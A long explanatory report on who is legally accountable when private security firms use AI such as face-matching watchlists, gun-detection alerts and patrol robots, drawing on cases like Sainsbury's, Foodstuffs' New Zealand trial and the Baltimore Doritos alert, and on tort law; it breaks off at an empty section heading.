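# Who answers when private firms use AI for security: liability, immunity and international codes

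## What coercive security work do private firms give to AI, and where can accountability fail?

Private security is the business of protecting people and property for a paying client, for example with guards, store detectives and camera control rooms. Anyone who watches, identifies, turns away, stops, holds or uses force against people without their agreement, in order to protect persons or property, performs a coercive security function. Shops, mines, warehouses and security companies now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work, chiefly software that matches faces or detects unusual movement in video. Some also use drones and robots to carry the cameras.

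The firm that uses such a system is the deployer, and the firm that makes or supplies it is the vendor. A private military and security company (PMSC) sells guarding, detention, surveillance, interrogation or armed services, so the term covers both a contractor guarding a supermarket and one providing armed escorts in a war zone. It can also cover technology firms. The industry's voluntary code, which the International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees, applies to any company that provides security services "irrespective of how such company describes itself", as ICoCA's *Ensuring Responsible Security in the Digital Age* points out.

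An accountability gap exists when someone suffers a wrong and nobody can in practice make any person, firm or state answer for it. Philosophers use a similar phrase, responsibility gap, for the narrower claim that no human deserves blame for some acts of a learning machine. Either gap can exist without the other, since a firm may have to pay for a harm that was nobody's fault, and a clearly guilty firm may never have to answer for a wrong because no court will hear the case.

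### What the machines decide and what people decide

Firms have automated surveillance further than any other security function. In October 2026 the guarding company Securitas and the robotics firm Asylon agreed a five-year, $17 million contract to deploy 26 autonomous machines for a large US infrastructure operator. The machines include robot dogs and drones that launch from a box, and Asylon's software supplies live video and analytics (Koetsier, 2026, *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever*). Human teams work alongside them, some on site and some remotely. Under this arrangement, the machines patrol and flag anything that may need attention, while a person judges whether someone is an intruder and decides how to respond.

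Other patrol robots work in much the same way. ICoCA describes a Swiss robot guard, Ascento, that alerts human guards through an app when it detects an intruder. It also describes machines in Singapore that tell drivers outside shopping malls to move along and use sirens and lights to deter unwanted behaviour, with human officers on hand to intervene. Aiming a siren at a person is already mild coercion, but the patrol robots and drones now sold to firms usually go little further than that. They observe, report and warn, and "autonomous" in a sales announcement mostly means that they walk or fly by themselves.

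Denial of entry depends more on software, because a face match can determine whom a firm turns away. The British company Facewatch runs the best-known example. Its system compares shoppers' faces with a watchlist of stored identities and alerts staff when it finds a match. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's expanded its use of the system from two pilot stores in September 2025 to more than 55, and in 2026 announced that it would add another 150 before Christmas, according to Retail Systems' *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition rollout to 200 supermarkets*. The company says that staff review every alert before anyone acts on it.

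The software decides only whether two faces look alike. People act before and after that, and the decision that matters most may come long before the alert. Facewatch's customers compile the list, and a shop can add someone who has been neither investigated nor convicted, according to Big Brother Watch (2025), a British group that campaigns against the technology. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), an unsigned blog essay, summarises a 2022 complaint in which the group's lawyers said that a report from one store reached subscribing businesses within eight miles in London and up to 46 miles in the most remote countryside. A store worker's suspicion thus becomes an instruction to staff in other shops who have never met the person.

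Enforcement means directing guards, police, robots or drones towards someone, or using force. Facewatch has moved from alerting shop staff to alerting the police. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company would alert officers when "the most serious offenders" matched, in four seconds on average, with a launch due in autumn. By November the company was rolling out a related product, Facewatch Live. According to Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), it lets the company send people's photographs to the police without those people knowing. In the alert system, the software picks the person and summons the officer. The officer still decides whether to come, whom to stop and how, but arrives with a belief that came from the software. Someone could glance at two photographs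 in four seconds, but could not check whether the watchlist entry was true.

In the documented private cases, people still make the decision to use force. American contractors at aid sites in Gaza run by the US- and Israel-backed Gaza Humanitarian Foundation told the Associated Press in 2025 that guards had fired live ammunition as hungry Palestinians sought food, according to The National's *US contractors guarding Gaza aid sites admit to firing live ammunition* (2025). American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched the camera feeds together in a control room, and one contractor said that some cameras used face recognition, according to iNFOnews' *Takeaways from AP’s report into claims of excessive force by American contractors*. The same contractor said that staff had orders to photograph anyone who looked "out of place" and that the pictures were added to the face database. Safe Reach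 Solutions, the company that had given those orders, denied gathering intelligence and said it had never used biometrics, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also records. Even on the whistleblower's account, guards decided to shoot, and the software was used only to sort faces. Armies divide the work in a similar way. ICoCA notes that states keep the piloting of military drones to themselves, while contractors often process the imagery and so influence whom the strikes hit.

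Facial-recognition gates, which are in common use, do coerce people without a human in the loop. They stay locked to anyone they don't recognise, before any guard is involved.

### Where a private firm gets the power to coerce

The law gives software no powers, so a firm can lawfully do something to someone through a machine only by using a power that an owner, a merchant, an ordinary citizen or a state already had.

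The broadest source of private security powers is the owner's right to exclude. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, whoever controls private land can generally refuse a visitor or tell one to leave. A visitor who stays becomes a trespasser, whom the owner may remove with reasonable force. The owner needs no evidence against the visitor and may be mistaken. Discrimination law limits this right, and a contract, such as an employment contract, may too, but a shop that bars an innocent customer because of a false face match does not break property law by doing so. This is why automated exclusion has spread so easily. A wrongly barred customer must rely on other areas of law, such as data protection, discrimination or defamation.

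Security staff need specific legal authority to detain someone. Most US states recognise a shopkeeper's privilege, which allows a merchant who reasonably suspects theft to detain the suspect for a reasonable time and in a reasonable manner while investigating. The privilege concerns goods taken now, so it fits watchlists badly, because a match usually points to something the person allegedly did on an earlier visit. English law has no such rule, and store detectives there rely on citizen's arrest, the power of any member of the public to arrest for certain offences. In England and Wales, a private person can lawfully arrest someone for a past crime only if the crime actually happened, whereas a constable needs only reasonable grounds to suspect that it did. A guard who acts on a false alert, one that names the wrong person or reports a threat that isn't there, therefore runs a legal risk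 that a police officer acting on the same alert may not.

Security licences usually grant no additional power. A British licence permits a person to work as a guard after background checks and training, but it confers no right to arrest or search. Only people need the licence, so a firm can use cameras or robot dogs without one. Firms gain additional power when a state hires them to run a prison, hold migrants or guard a base and delegates part of its authority to them by statute or contract. ICoCA warns that such outsourcing creates a grey area in which legal responsibilities "can become diluted".

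### The gate example

In a hypothetical case, a mining company hires a security company to control access to its site. The security company runs a face-matching gate that it bought from a vendor. The gate mistakes a worker for a banned person and locks. The worker walks away along the fence, and a drone follows. The system sends a guard, who breaks the worker's arm while trying to restrain them.

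Mines already have the technology the story needs. *Evaluating Technological Awareness in South African Hard Rock Mining Operations* (2025), a survey of the South African industry, found that face-recognition clocking was among the best-known new technologies in the industry. Turnstiles that lock against illegal miners have been on the market since 2012, when the supplier Gensys released one it had tested in Johannesburg, according to Creamer Media's *System helps curb illegal mining and improves safety*. SecuritySA's trade article *Integrating biometrics and operations* promotes a face reader for mines that handles up to 18 people a minute. The automatic dispatch of the guard is the least ordinary step, but the system only sends the guard, and a person uses the force.

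The gate example has a vendor, a security company that deploys the system, and a client. A state that licenses the guards, owns the mine or buys the service adds a fourth party. Real chains can be more complicated. sUAS News' *High Lander to Power Autonomous Aerial Security for Critical SolarInfrastructure* (2026) carried a company announcement about the Ta'anakh solar project in Israel. According to the announcement, High Lander supplies drone-fleet software under an agreement with the energy ministry, Cando Drones is a second technology supplier, and the security firm G1 manages and secures the facility. In the United States, a logistics company ordered its third self-driving patrol vehicle from the vendor RAD to support security at a cosmetics maker's premises, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *RAD Builds ROAMEO Presence With Third Order From Logistics Client* (2026). Someone hurt at either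 site might not know about many of the firms involved.

These parties can answer in four quite different ways:

- Civil responsibility means that the worker sues, usually for money, and must show that a defendant's wrong more likely than not caused the harm.
- Criminal responsibility means that a public prosecutor tries to convict a person or a company, normally on proof beyond reasonable doubt and normally with proof of a guilty state of mind.
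- Regulatory responsibility runs to an authority, such as a data protection office or a licensing board, which can fine a firm or order it to stop. The worker need not sue and as a rule receives nothing from the fine.
- State responsibility belongs to international law and makes a state liable for wrongful acts that the law attributes to it, which can include acts of a company exercising the state's authority.

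One event can give rise to all four, but success under one does not bring success under another. For example, the guard might go to prison while the worker's hospital bill stays unpaid.

### Six ways accountability can fail

The worker may be unable to prove what happened, because the firms hold the match score, the watchlist entry, the drone footage and the message that sent the guard. Eastern Eye's *Sainsbury's wrongly ejects shopper over facial recognition error* reports that staff wrongly removed a shopper, Warren Rajah, from a south London store in early 2026. To show that he was not on Facewatch's watchlist, he had to send the company a formal request for his data, with a photograph and a copy of his passport. Someone who never learns that AI played a part would not think to make such a request.

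Each party may also blame another. Facewatch told Rajah that it "did not play any part" in what happened, and Sainsbury's said that the technology was not at fault, according to Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition*. Both statements may well have been accurate. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender* explained that staff had confused him with somebody else on the system, so the alert could be correct and the result still wrong. Sainsbury's eventually accepted the error and apologised, so accountability was delayed more than absent. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, an October 2026 feature on wrongly accused shoppers, nonetheless found "a dizzying lack of clarity about who is to blame" when the technology goes wrong. In the gate example, more parties could shift the blame. The vendor can point to the match threshold that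 the security company chose, the security company to the list of banned people that the mine supplied, the mine to its contract, and the guard to the alert.

Criminal liability is also hard to establish, because serious offences generally require intention, knowledge or recklessness. The guard may honestly have believed that the worker was a dangerous intruder. The engineers who trained the face matcher had never heard of the mine, and whoever set the system to dispatch guards automatically was asleep when it did so. None of them may have had the state of mind that the offence requires. A software error can therefore leave no one criminally liable for an attack that would have been an assault if the guard had recognised the worker as a colleague.

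Immunity, by contrast, can protect a firm even when it is clearly at fault. If the mine supplied a government or the security company was guarding it on an army's orders, the firm might argue that it shares some of the government's protection from suit. A court that accepts the argument ends the case without deciding who was to blame.

A case can also fail because no court will hear it. Suppose the mine is in a country whose courts barely function and the security company is based in Europe or North America. Judges in the company's home country may decide that the case belongs in the country where the injury happened. The Gaza sites show how hard it can be to find a court. The guards worked for an American contractor, American analysts shared a control room with Israeli soldiers, the injured people live in a war zone, and the companies dispute even what equipment they used.

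Finally, the worker may win the case and still get no useful remedy. The security company may be a shell with no assets or insurance, or it may dissolve and reopen under another name. Money may also not be enough. A court can award damages for a broken arm, but if the mistaken match stays on a watchlist that other mines consult, they will refuse the worker entry too.

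## How do these systems go wrong, and do human checkers catch the errors?

The worker in the gate example found the gate locked because the software matched the wrong face, but errors can also enter such a system long before or long after the software compares faces. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand cooperative whose members run more than 300 food shops, describes every step in unusual detail in its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The procedures show where an error can start and who has a chance to catch it.

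### The steps between a suspicion and a guard

Staff add a person to the shop's watchlist, using a picture from ordinary security footage, if they reasonably believe the person has been violent or abusive, has stolen expensive goods, or has helped someone else to do so. Two trained employees must agree, and they may not enrol children or people with disabilities. An offender can stay on the list for up to two years. Like Facewatch's list, this one rests on the shop's own suspicion, so it can wrongly include someone whom the software then recognises correctly. More accurate matching would not prevent this kind of error. In 2025, the BBC reported that two Home Bargains shops in Greater Manchester had turned away a woman because Facewatch's list recorded her as a thief, although she had paid for the goods in question.

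Next, cameras capture the face of everyone who enters, and software turns each image into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. Bad light, an awkward angle or a poor watchlist picture makes the template less reliable. According to Sagen's critical guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner criticised Foodstuffs for not removing low-quality watchlist images before it started using the system, and named that failure as one of four causes of a serious misidentification.

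The software then compares the visitor's template with every template on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. Staff receive an alert if a score passes a threshold, which the shops have set at 93%. The score is a position on the vendor's scale, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person. The chance that an alert is right also depends on how many listed people enter the shop. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more of the people the shop is looking for.

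Two trained employees must then compare the pictures, and nobody acts on the match unless both confirm it. Staff then approach the person, sometimes with a hired guard, but they can walk up to the wrong customer even when the alert was correct. The mine's gate, by contrast, locks as soon as a score passes the threshold, and the first human to judge the match is the guard the system has already sent.

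Gun detection software looks for objects that resemble weapons instead of checking a watchlist, but the later steps come in the same order: a score, a threshold, an alert, a review and a response.

### Why an accurate matcher still raises false alerts

Suppose a facial recognition system mistakes one stranger for another once in a million comparisons. A shop's watchlist holds 1,000 people, so the system compares each visitor with 1,000 faces, and an innocent visitor has about a one-in-1,000 chance of setting off an alert. In a month, 100,000 people come in. Twenty of them are on the list, and the system recognises 95% of those, so staff receive 19 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. About five in six alerts are wrong, although the system raises no alert for 99.9% of innocent visitors.

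Let p be the share of visitors who are on the list, s the share of listed visitors the system recognises, and f the share of other visitors who set off an alert. The share of alerts that are correct is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). When p is tiny, false alerts far outnumber correct ones even if f is small. With the numbers above, the formula gives 16%.

The shop could raise the threshold. If this cut false matches to one in ten million comparisons but lowered the share of listed visitors recognised from 95% to 90%, staff would receive 18 correct alerts and about ten false ones, so 64% of alerts would be correct.

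Sharing lists between shops, by contrast, raises the proportion of false alerts. Each added face gives every visitor one more chance of a false match, but most thieves from distant shops will never visit this one. If sharing expands the list to 10,000 people and only doubles the number of listed visitors to 40, the original matcher produces 38 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Foodstuffs keeps each shop's list separate, whereas Facewatch's business depends on sharing lists.

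The results would be worse at the mine, because banned people rarely try to get in. If 2,000 workers pass the gate on 250 days a year and the list holds 200 people, the first matcher would wrongly lock the gate about 100 times a year, while banned people might try to enter only a handful of times. Those errors would not be spread evenly across the workforce, because a worker who looks like a banned person would be at risk every morning.

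The results of Foodstuffs' 2024 trial of the system resemble the stricter case. Cameras in 25 supermarkets scanned 225,972,004 faces, and the system raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, or 69%, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). The other 534 amount to one for every 423,000 scans, but the cameras scanned the same people many times, so the rate per visitor was higher. It is also a mistake to read the system's score as the probability of a correct match. The threshold never fell below 90% during the trial, so if a 90% score had meant a 90% chance of a correct match, staff should have left at most about 174 alerts unconfirmed, but they did not confirm 534. Some of those may have been correct matches that staff could not verify, and some of the confirmed ones may have been wrong, since the only test was the staff's judgement.

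Because guns are rarer in schools than shoplifters are in shops, alerts about them are less reliable. The Virginia company Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in the footage of existing security cameras, and its employees check what the software flags. In the schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, they filtered out 96% of the flagged objects. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports a state watchdog's finding that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required a call to the police, so fewer than one flagged object in 2,500 led to a necessary call. Matthews rightly warns against calling this a 99% error rate, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a look. But a person who receives such an alert should start by assuming that there is no gun.

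With gun detection too, raising the alert threshold to reduce false alarms increases the risk of missing a real weapon. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its system was running and failed to detect the gunman's pistol.

### The New Zealand supermarket trial

The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended that Foodstuffs test face recognition before adopting it, and opened an inquiry during the trial, which ran from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The watchlists were meant to cover seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence. Shops deleted faces that matched nobody on the lists, and two employees had to verify each match. Partway through the trial, Foodstuffs raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%, partly to reduce what the Office of the Privacy Commissioner calls the "computer says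 yes" risk, that staff will simply obey an alert.

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that the system cut serious harmful behaviour, including assaults and abuse, by 16%, or about 100 incidents. According to BusinessDesk's *Foodstuffs' facial recognition trial reduces harm incidents by 16%*, Scarlatti's director said about half of the reduction came from staff approaching repeat offenders before they did anything more. The rest presumably came from deterrence, which depends less on how well the software matches faces. Foodstuffs has kept the system in use, and by July 2026 the evaluator estimated that it had reduced such incidents by 13%, avoiding 369 in total.

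The estimate rests on a weaker design than the company had planned. Foodstuffs had meant to compare its 25 shops with others that lacked the system. According to Sagen, those other shops sent in less and less data, so the evaluator instead compared how outcomes changed over time in shops that had not been randomly assigned. The 16% fall could therefore partly reflect other differences between the shops. It is reasonable evidence that the system reduced violence, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

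The count of mistakes rose with closer scrutiny. When the trial ended, the company reported one misidentification and four customers whose identity staff had settled only by speaking to them, according to 1News' *Foodstuffs claims success in facial recognition trial* (2024). The inquiry found that staff had approached nine people they had mistaken for someone else and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). Sagen points to a further 104 alerts in the inquiry's report for which the shops' notes don't establish whether staff had the right person or had approached anyone. Staff therefore wrongly approached someone after at least 0.5% of alerts, and after about 7% at most, if all 104 unclear alerts led to a wrongful approach. The true rate is probably closer to the lower figure, but better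 records would have settled the matter. The evaluator also judged that face recognition most likely increased the chance of staff approaching someone by mistake.

Nobody can say whether these mistakes affected Māori or Pacific shoppers more than others. The vendor had not trained its software on New Zealand's population, and Foodstuffs gathered no evidence on whether the errors were discriminatory, according to Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*. Staff wrongly removed one woman from a Rotorua supermarket, and she took a discrimination claim to the country's Human Rights Review Tribunal.

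In June 2025 the Commissioner concluded that the trial had complied with the Privacy Act. He found that scanning every customer was highly intrusive, but that the safeguards had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level and the benefits outweighed the nine errors. He limited the finding to the trial as Foodstuffs had run it and told the company to monitor the effect of skin tone on accuracy. The privacy lawyer Warner quotes the office in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* as saying that its finding was "not a green light" for other retailers. The Commissioner also insisted on human checks because he could not rule out bias in the software, so his decision depends heavily on the people who review the alerts.

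### How well people check a machine's answer

The Foodstuffs reviewers seem to have done well. They declined to confirm 534 alerts, and the inquiry could establish only nine wrongful approaches. Experiments are less reassuring, mainly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly.

Comparing unfamiliar faces is difficult even without that pressure. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of candidates that a matcher had drawn from a passport database and asked them to find the person in a given photograph. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so people can be skilled at this task, but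 ordinary practice does not produce that skill. A shop that tells its guards to "check the match" is asking them to do a task that passport officers did badly.

A machine's verdict also affects how people judge a match. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two pictures showed the same person. Some of the pictures were labelled "same" or "different", supposedly an earlier decision by a computer or another person. The label shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source it named. Volunteers who saw a label could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as those who saw none, but the label changed how much resemblance they required before they said yes. An alert works the same way, because it gives the employee the system's answer before they check it.

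In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo and colleagues, 2024), participants judged the guilt of fictional defendants with help from a supposed AI system that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before forming their own view. In a shop or a control room, the alert always comes first, because it is the reason staff look at that customer. A second reviewer could judge the two pictures without knowing what the software or the first reviewer had concluded, but a rule that two people must agree does not by itself require this.

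Training may help human checkers catch AI errors, though a little training may not. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to relying on it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off with greater experience. A guard with only one briefing may well belong to the middle group.

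Reviewers' expectations also affect their judgments. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for target objects in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners do. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Shop staff, who find that most alerts are correct, may drift towards approving them. Staff who review gun alerts learn that almost all are harmless, and may one day dismiss a real gun. None of these experiments put participants in a real shop facing an angry customer, so they show the direction of the bias better than its size on the job.

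### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him through a school camera and put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit he and three friends later filed. The Baltimore Banner reported that state investigators concluded the software had reacted to the position of his hand and an object that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A public school system deployed the software, but a private vendor made the first human check, and Omnilert sells the same product to businesses.

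Its employees looked at the image and forwarded it at 7:04 p.m. The alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the county police. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the police department had reviewed the image, seen no threat and cancelled the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the school system's rules, only its safety office could validate an alert and call the police. Everyone else, including the principal, received the alert for information.

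At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct. The principal had opened the link in the text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture, but had not seen the second message cancelling the alert. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user miss it. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon." In less than 20 minutes, a doubtful image that three people had already dismissed had led to a report of an armed person. Officers drew their guns, then handcuffed and searched the students. They found no weapon. Their body camera footage shows officers doubting the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

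Several people could have stopped this. Omnilert's reviewers could have rejected the image. The principal could have confirmed the alert with the safety office before reporting it, and did try to reach safety staff, though the published accounts don't make clear when. The school's officer or the precinct could have asked whether the alert was still active. The human check worked, because one of the police department's own people had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first car arrived, but the armed officers never learned of the cancellation.

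Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that its system had operated as designed, and the police defended their response. The school system retrained its administrators and accepted the recommendations of the state's Inspector General for Education, who found no racial bias in the alert but criticised the way notifications worked. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. The four students sued in November 2026, more than a year after the incident. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. They accuse Omnilert of negligence and the police of an unlawful search. Omnilert then said that it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over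 AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). No court has yet decided any of the claims.

### A correct alert and the wrong shopper

The error in Warren Rajah's case came at a later step, when Sainsbury's staff confused the shopper with someone on Facewatch's watchlist. Only the employees in the store, who saw the alert, could have stopped the response, by comparing the picture with the man in front of them. In the review that Sainsbury's promises for every alert, staff check whether two pictures show the same person, but not necessarily whether that person is the customer an employee is about to stop.

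Beyond its apology, the supermarket did not answer for the mistake. No published account names the employee who picked out Rajah or describes any consequence for that person.

### Does the nearest human take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators with limited control over a technology can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares them to the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where investigators faulted operators whose instruments had misled them about a stuck valve.

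The Kenwood case fits the crumple-zone pattern only in part. It fits in that the school system placed the fault at the principal's step and proposed retraining as the cure, while Omnilert said that its product had worked. But the principal had real control over the decision to report the alert and broke the rules in reporting it, so some of the blame was deserved. Others were blamed too. The Inspector General also faulted the design of the notifications, and the students are suing the vendor and the public bodies along with the individuals.

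At Sainsbury's, the statement that the technology was not at fault attributed the error to shop staff. The claim about the technology may have been true of the face matcher, but it was less true of the whole arrangement, in which Sainsbury's chose to send busy employees a photograph and have them find the person in a crowded shop. But Sainsbury's apologised in its own name, so the company took the public criticism rather than any individual worker.

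Elish's idea helps explain the Foodstuffs trial. The inquiry attributed all nine wrongful approaches to human error, and 1News reported that the supermarket that wrongly identified one woman called the mistake a "genuine case of human error". Yet managers had also accepted poor watchlist pictures and a lower match threshold than the one they later adopted. When two people must confirm every match, any wrongful approach counts as their mistake, however many bad alerts the software sends. Attributing every case to human error therefore does not show that the software works well.

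The guard in the gate example would be an even more convenient person to blame. Nobody confirmed the match before the system sent him, and he was the only person who used force on the worker. He controlled how much force he used, but not the watchlist, the threshold or the message that led him to expect an intruder.

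## Who must pay when someone is wrongly shut out, detained or hurt?

The guard at the mine is seldom worth suing, even if he is the easiest person to blame, because he probably has little money. The firms involved have assets and insurance. In England and the United States, victims mainly get compensation from them through tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. A claimant must prove a set of facts, called the elements of the tort. Judges shaped most of these elements in disputes about what one human being did to another. Very few courts have ruled on a private firm's false alert, so lawyers mostly have to apply the old elements without close precedents.

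### Detention and force

False imprisonment is the complete restriction of someone's freedom of movement without lawful authority. The claimant has to prove only the restriction, and the defendant must then justify it. A guard's honest mistake about someone's identity does not by itself excuse the detention. The victim of a false alert therefore does not have to explain why the software failed, which makes this claim much easier to prove than negligence.

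False imprisonment requires complete confinement. Since *Bird v Jones* (1845), English judges have held that blocking someone's way in one direction is not imprisonment if they can leave in another, and US courts apply the same rule. Using a gate to keep a worker out of a mine is therefore not imprisonment, but using a security door to trap a shopper inside might be. The tort also requires an intention to confine. The better view is that a firm has that intention when it sets a door to lock on anyone who matches a list, even if nobody chose to detain that particular shopper. Similarly, a person who digs a pit trap intends to catch whoever falls in.

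Guards usually argue in their defence that they had lawful authority, and a Nevada case shows how a face recognition alert complicates that argument. In September 2023 the system at the Peppermill casino in Reno matched Jason Killinger, a truck driver, to a man the casino had barred for sleeping on its premises. In *Killinger v. Jager*, his lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2025), alleges that a guard checked his driving licence, apologised to him by name and backed off. Moments later, other guards surrounded him, handcuffed him and took him to their office. They told a police officer that the software had found a 100% match, although the barred man was five years older and 50 pounds lighter and had different coloured eyes. The officer took Killinger to jail, where his fingerprints proved who he was.

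Killinger sued the casino, which settled for an undisclosed amount, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. The settlement did not decide whether a facial recognition match entitles guards to handcuff someone. His separate suit against the officer and the city continues. The dispute with the city is largely about how it trained its police, according to Burt (2026), *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

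If the case against the casino had gone to trial, the Peppermill would probably have argued that its guards had probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that Killinger was trespassing. That defence succeeded in May 2026, when the Ninth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled for the South Point casino against a man its guards had detained, because they had probable cause to arrest him under Nevada's trespass law. It is harder to say whether a face match alone is enough. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The defendant was a police detective, and the judge was only deciding whether the suit could continue. But the reasoning would be hard to limit to police,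 because a match is no more reliable when a casino guard uses it.

Battery is an intentional touching without consent or lawful justification, so handcuffing the wrong person is usually both battery and false imprisonment. In England, a guard who misreads the situation and uses force in self-defence escapes civil liability if his mistaken belief was honest and reasonable. An alert can help him show that it was, because a guard whose employer has told him that an armed intruder is at the fence has better grounds for fear than one who merely sees a stranger. If the guard did nothing wrong, the employer can't be vicariously liable for his actions, and the victim would have to show that the employer itself was careless in sending him out with bad information.

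### False accusations

A person suing for defamation must show that the defendant made a damaging statement about them to someone else. In the United States, a private person must generally also prove that the statement was false and that the defendant was at least careless about its truth. In England, the defendant has to prove that the statement was true, but the claimant must show serious harm to their reputation and normally has a year to sue.

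A wrong watchlist entry fits this tort quite well. In 2026 Sports Direct managers accused a woman of being a thief after a Facewatch alert, and the system's record listed her as having stolen shoes the year before, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026). A false match is less straightforward because the list may correctly describe a real thief. The untrue statement is then the alert's message that this visitor is that thief. No employee wrote the message, but the firm running the system arranged for staff to receive it, so it makes sense to treat the firm as the publisher.

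Defamation claimants still face two obstacles. Both English and US courts protect some honest warnings between people with a common interest, such as shopkeepers who face the same thief. English claimants can defeat that protection by proving malice, which is hard when the accusation came from software. Serious harm is also difficult to show, because the people who see the entry are mostly shop workers who don't know the person. The law therefore protects a customer better when a manager calls them a thief in front of neighbours than when 300 shops quietly turn them away.

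English judges have had chances to settle some of this. In 2024 a 19-year-old known as Sara sued Facewatch and Home Bargains after a false match led staff to throw her out of a Manchester shop, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch, Met police face lawsuits after facial recognition misidentification*. In 2025 a 64-year-old woman began a legal complaint against the same two companies over an alleged theft of paracetamol worth less than £1, according to Big Brother Watch's *My mum is “scared to go shopping alone”* (2025). Neither dispute has yet produced a reported judgment. *The Data Brief*, from the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, noted in 2025 that private users of face recognition had not faced the legal scrutiny that police had.

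### Carelessness

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, broke it, and thereby caused damage of a kind the law recognises. Firms plainly owe a duty not to injure people physically. It is less clear when a firm using software has broken that duty, because every matching system makes mistakes and one false alert doesn't prove carelessness. The claimant needs evidence of careless choices, such as setting the match threshold too low, using blurred watchlist pictures, letting guards act on alerts nobody has reviewed, or changing nothing after a manager kept seeing false alerts. Alerts leave records, so a firm may find it harder to deny knowing about earlier errors than it would with human guards, whose misjudgements often go unrecorded.

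Blaming staff doesn't help a firm that wrongly removes a customer. In August 2026 Sainsbury's employees told Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, to leave a London store although he had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. The company said that staff had mishandled a valid alert and that the software was not at fault, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). That statement may protect Facewatch, the software's supplier, but it comes close to admitting that Sainsbury's employees were careless. A negligence claim would probably still fail, because English claimants must show physical injury, damaged property or a diagnosed psychiatric illness, and embarrassment alone is not enough. US courts impose similar limits.

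US plaintiffs often add claims for negligent hiring or supervision. They must prove that the employer knew or should have known that a worker was unfit, and that this unfitness caused the harm. English lawyers usually treat the same facts as ordinary negligence. A firm can similarly be careless with AI by choosing a poor system, failing to monitor its performance or leaving guards untrained. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer in Killinger's case has since attended a course on face recognition and testified that he wouldn't make the same decision again. Similar testimony from a private guard would be strong evidence that the employer should have trained him earlier.

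Negligent entrustment means handing something dangerous, typically a car or a gun, to a person who is obviously unfit to use it. A mining company that gave an alert system to a guard firm with a record of violence might be liable on this basis, though a court would first have to accept that software can count as something dangerous. Ordinary negligence covers the same facts more easily.

### Whose wrong is it?

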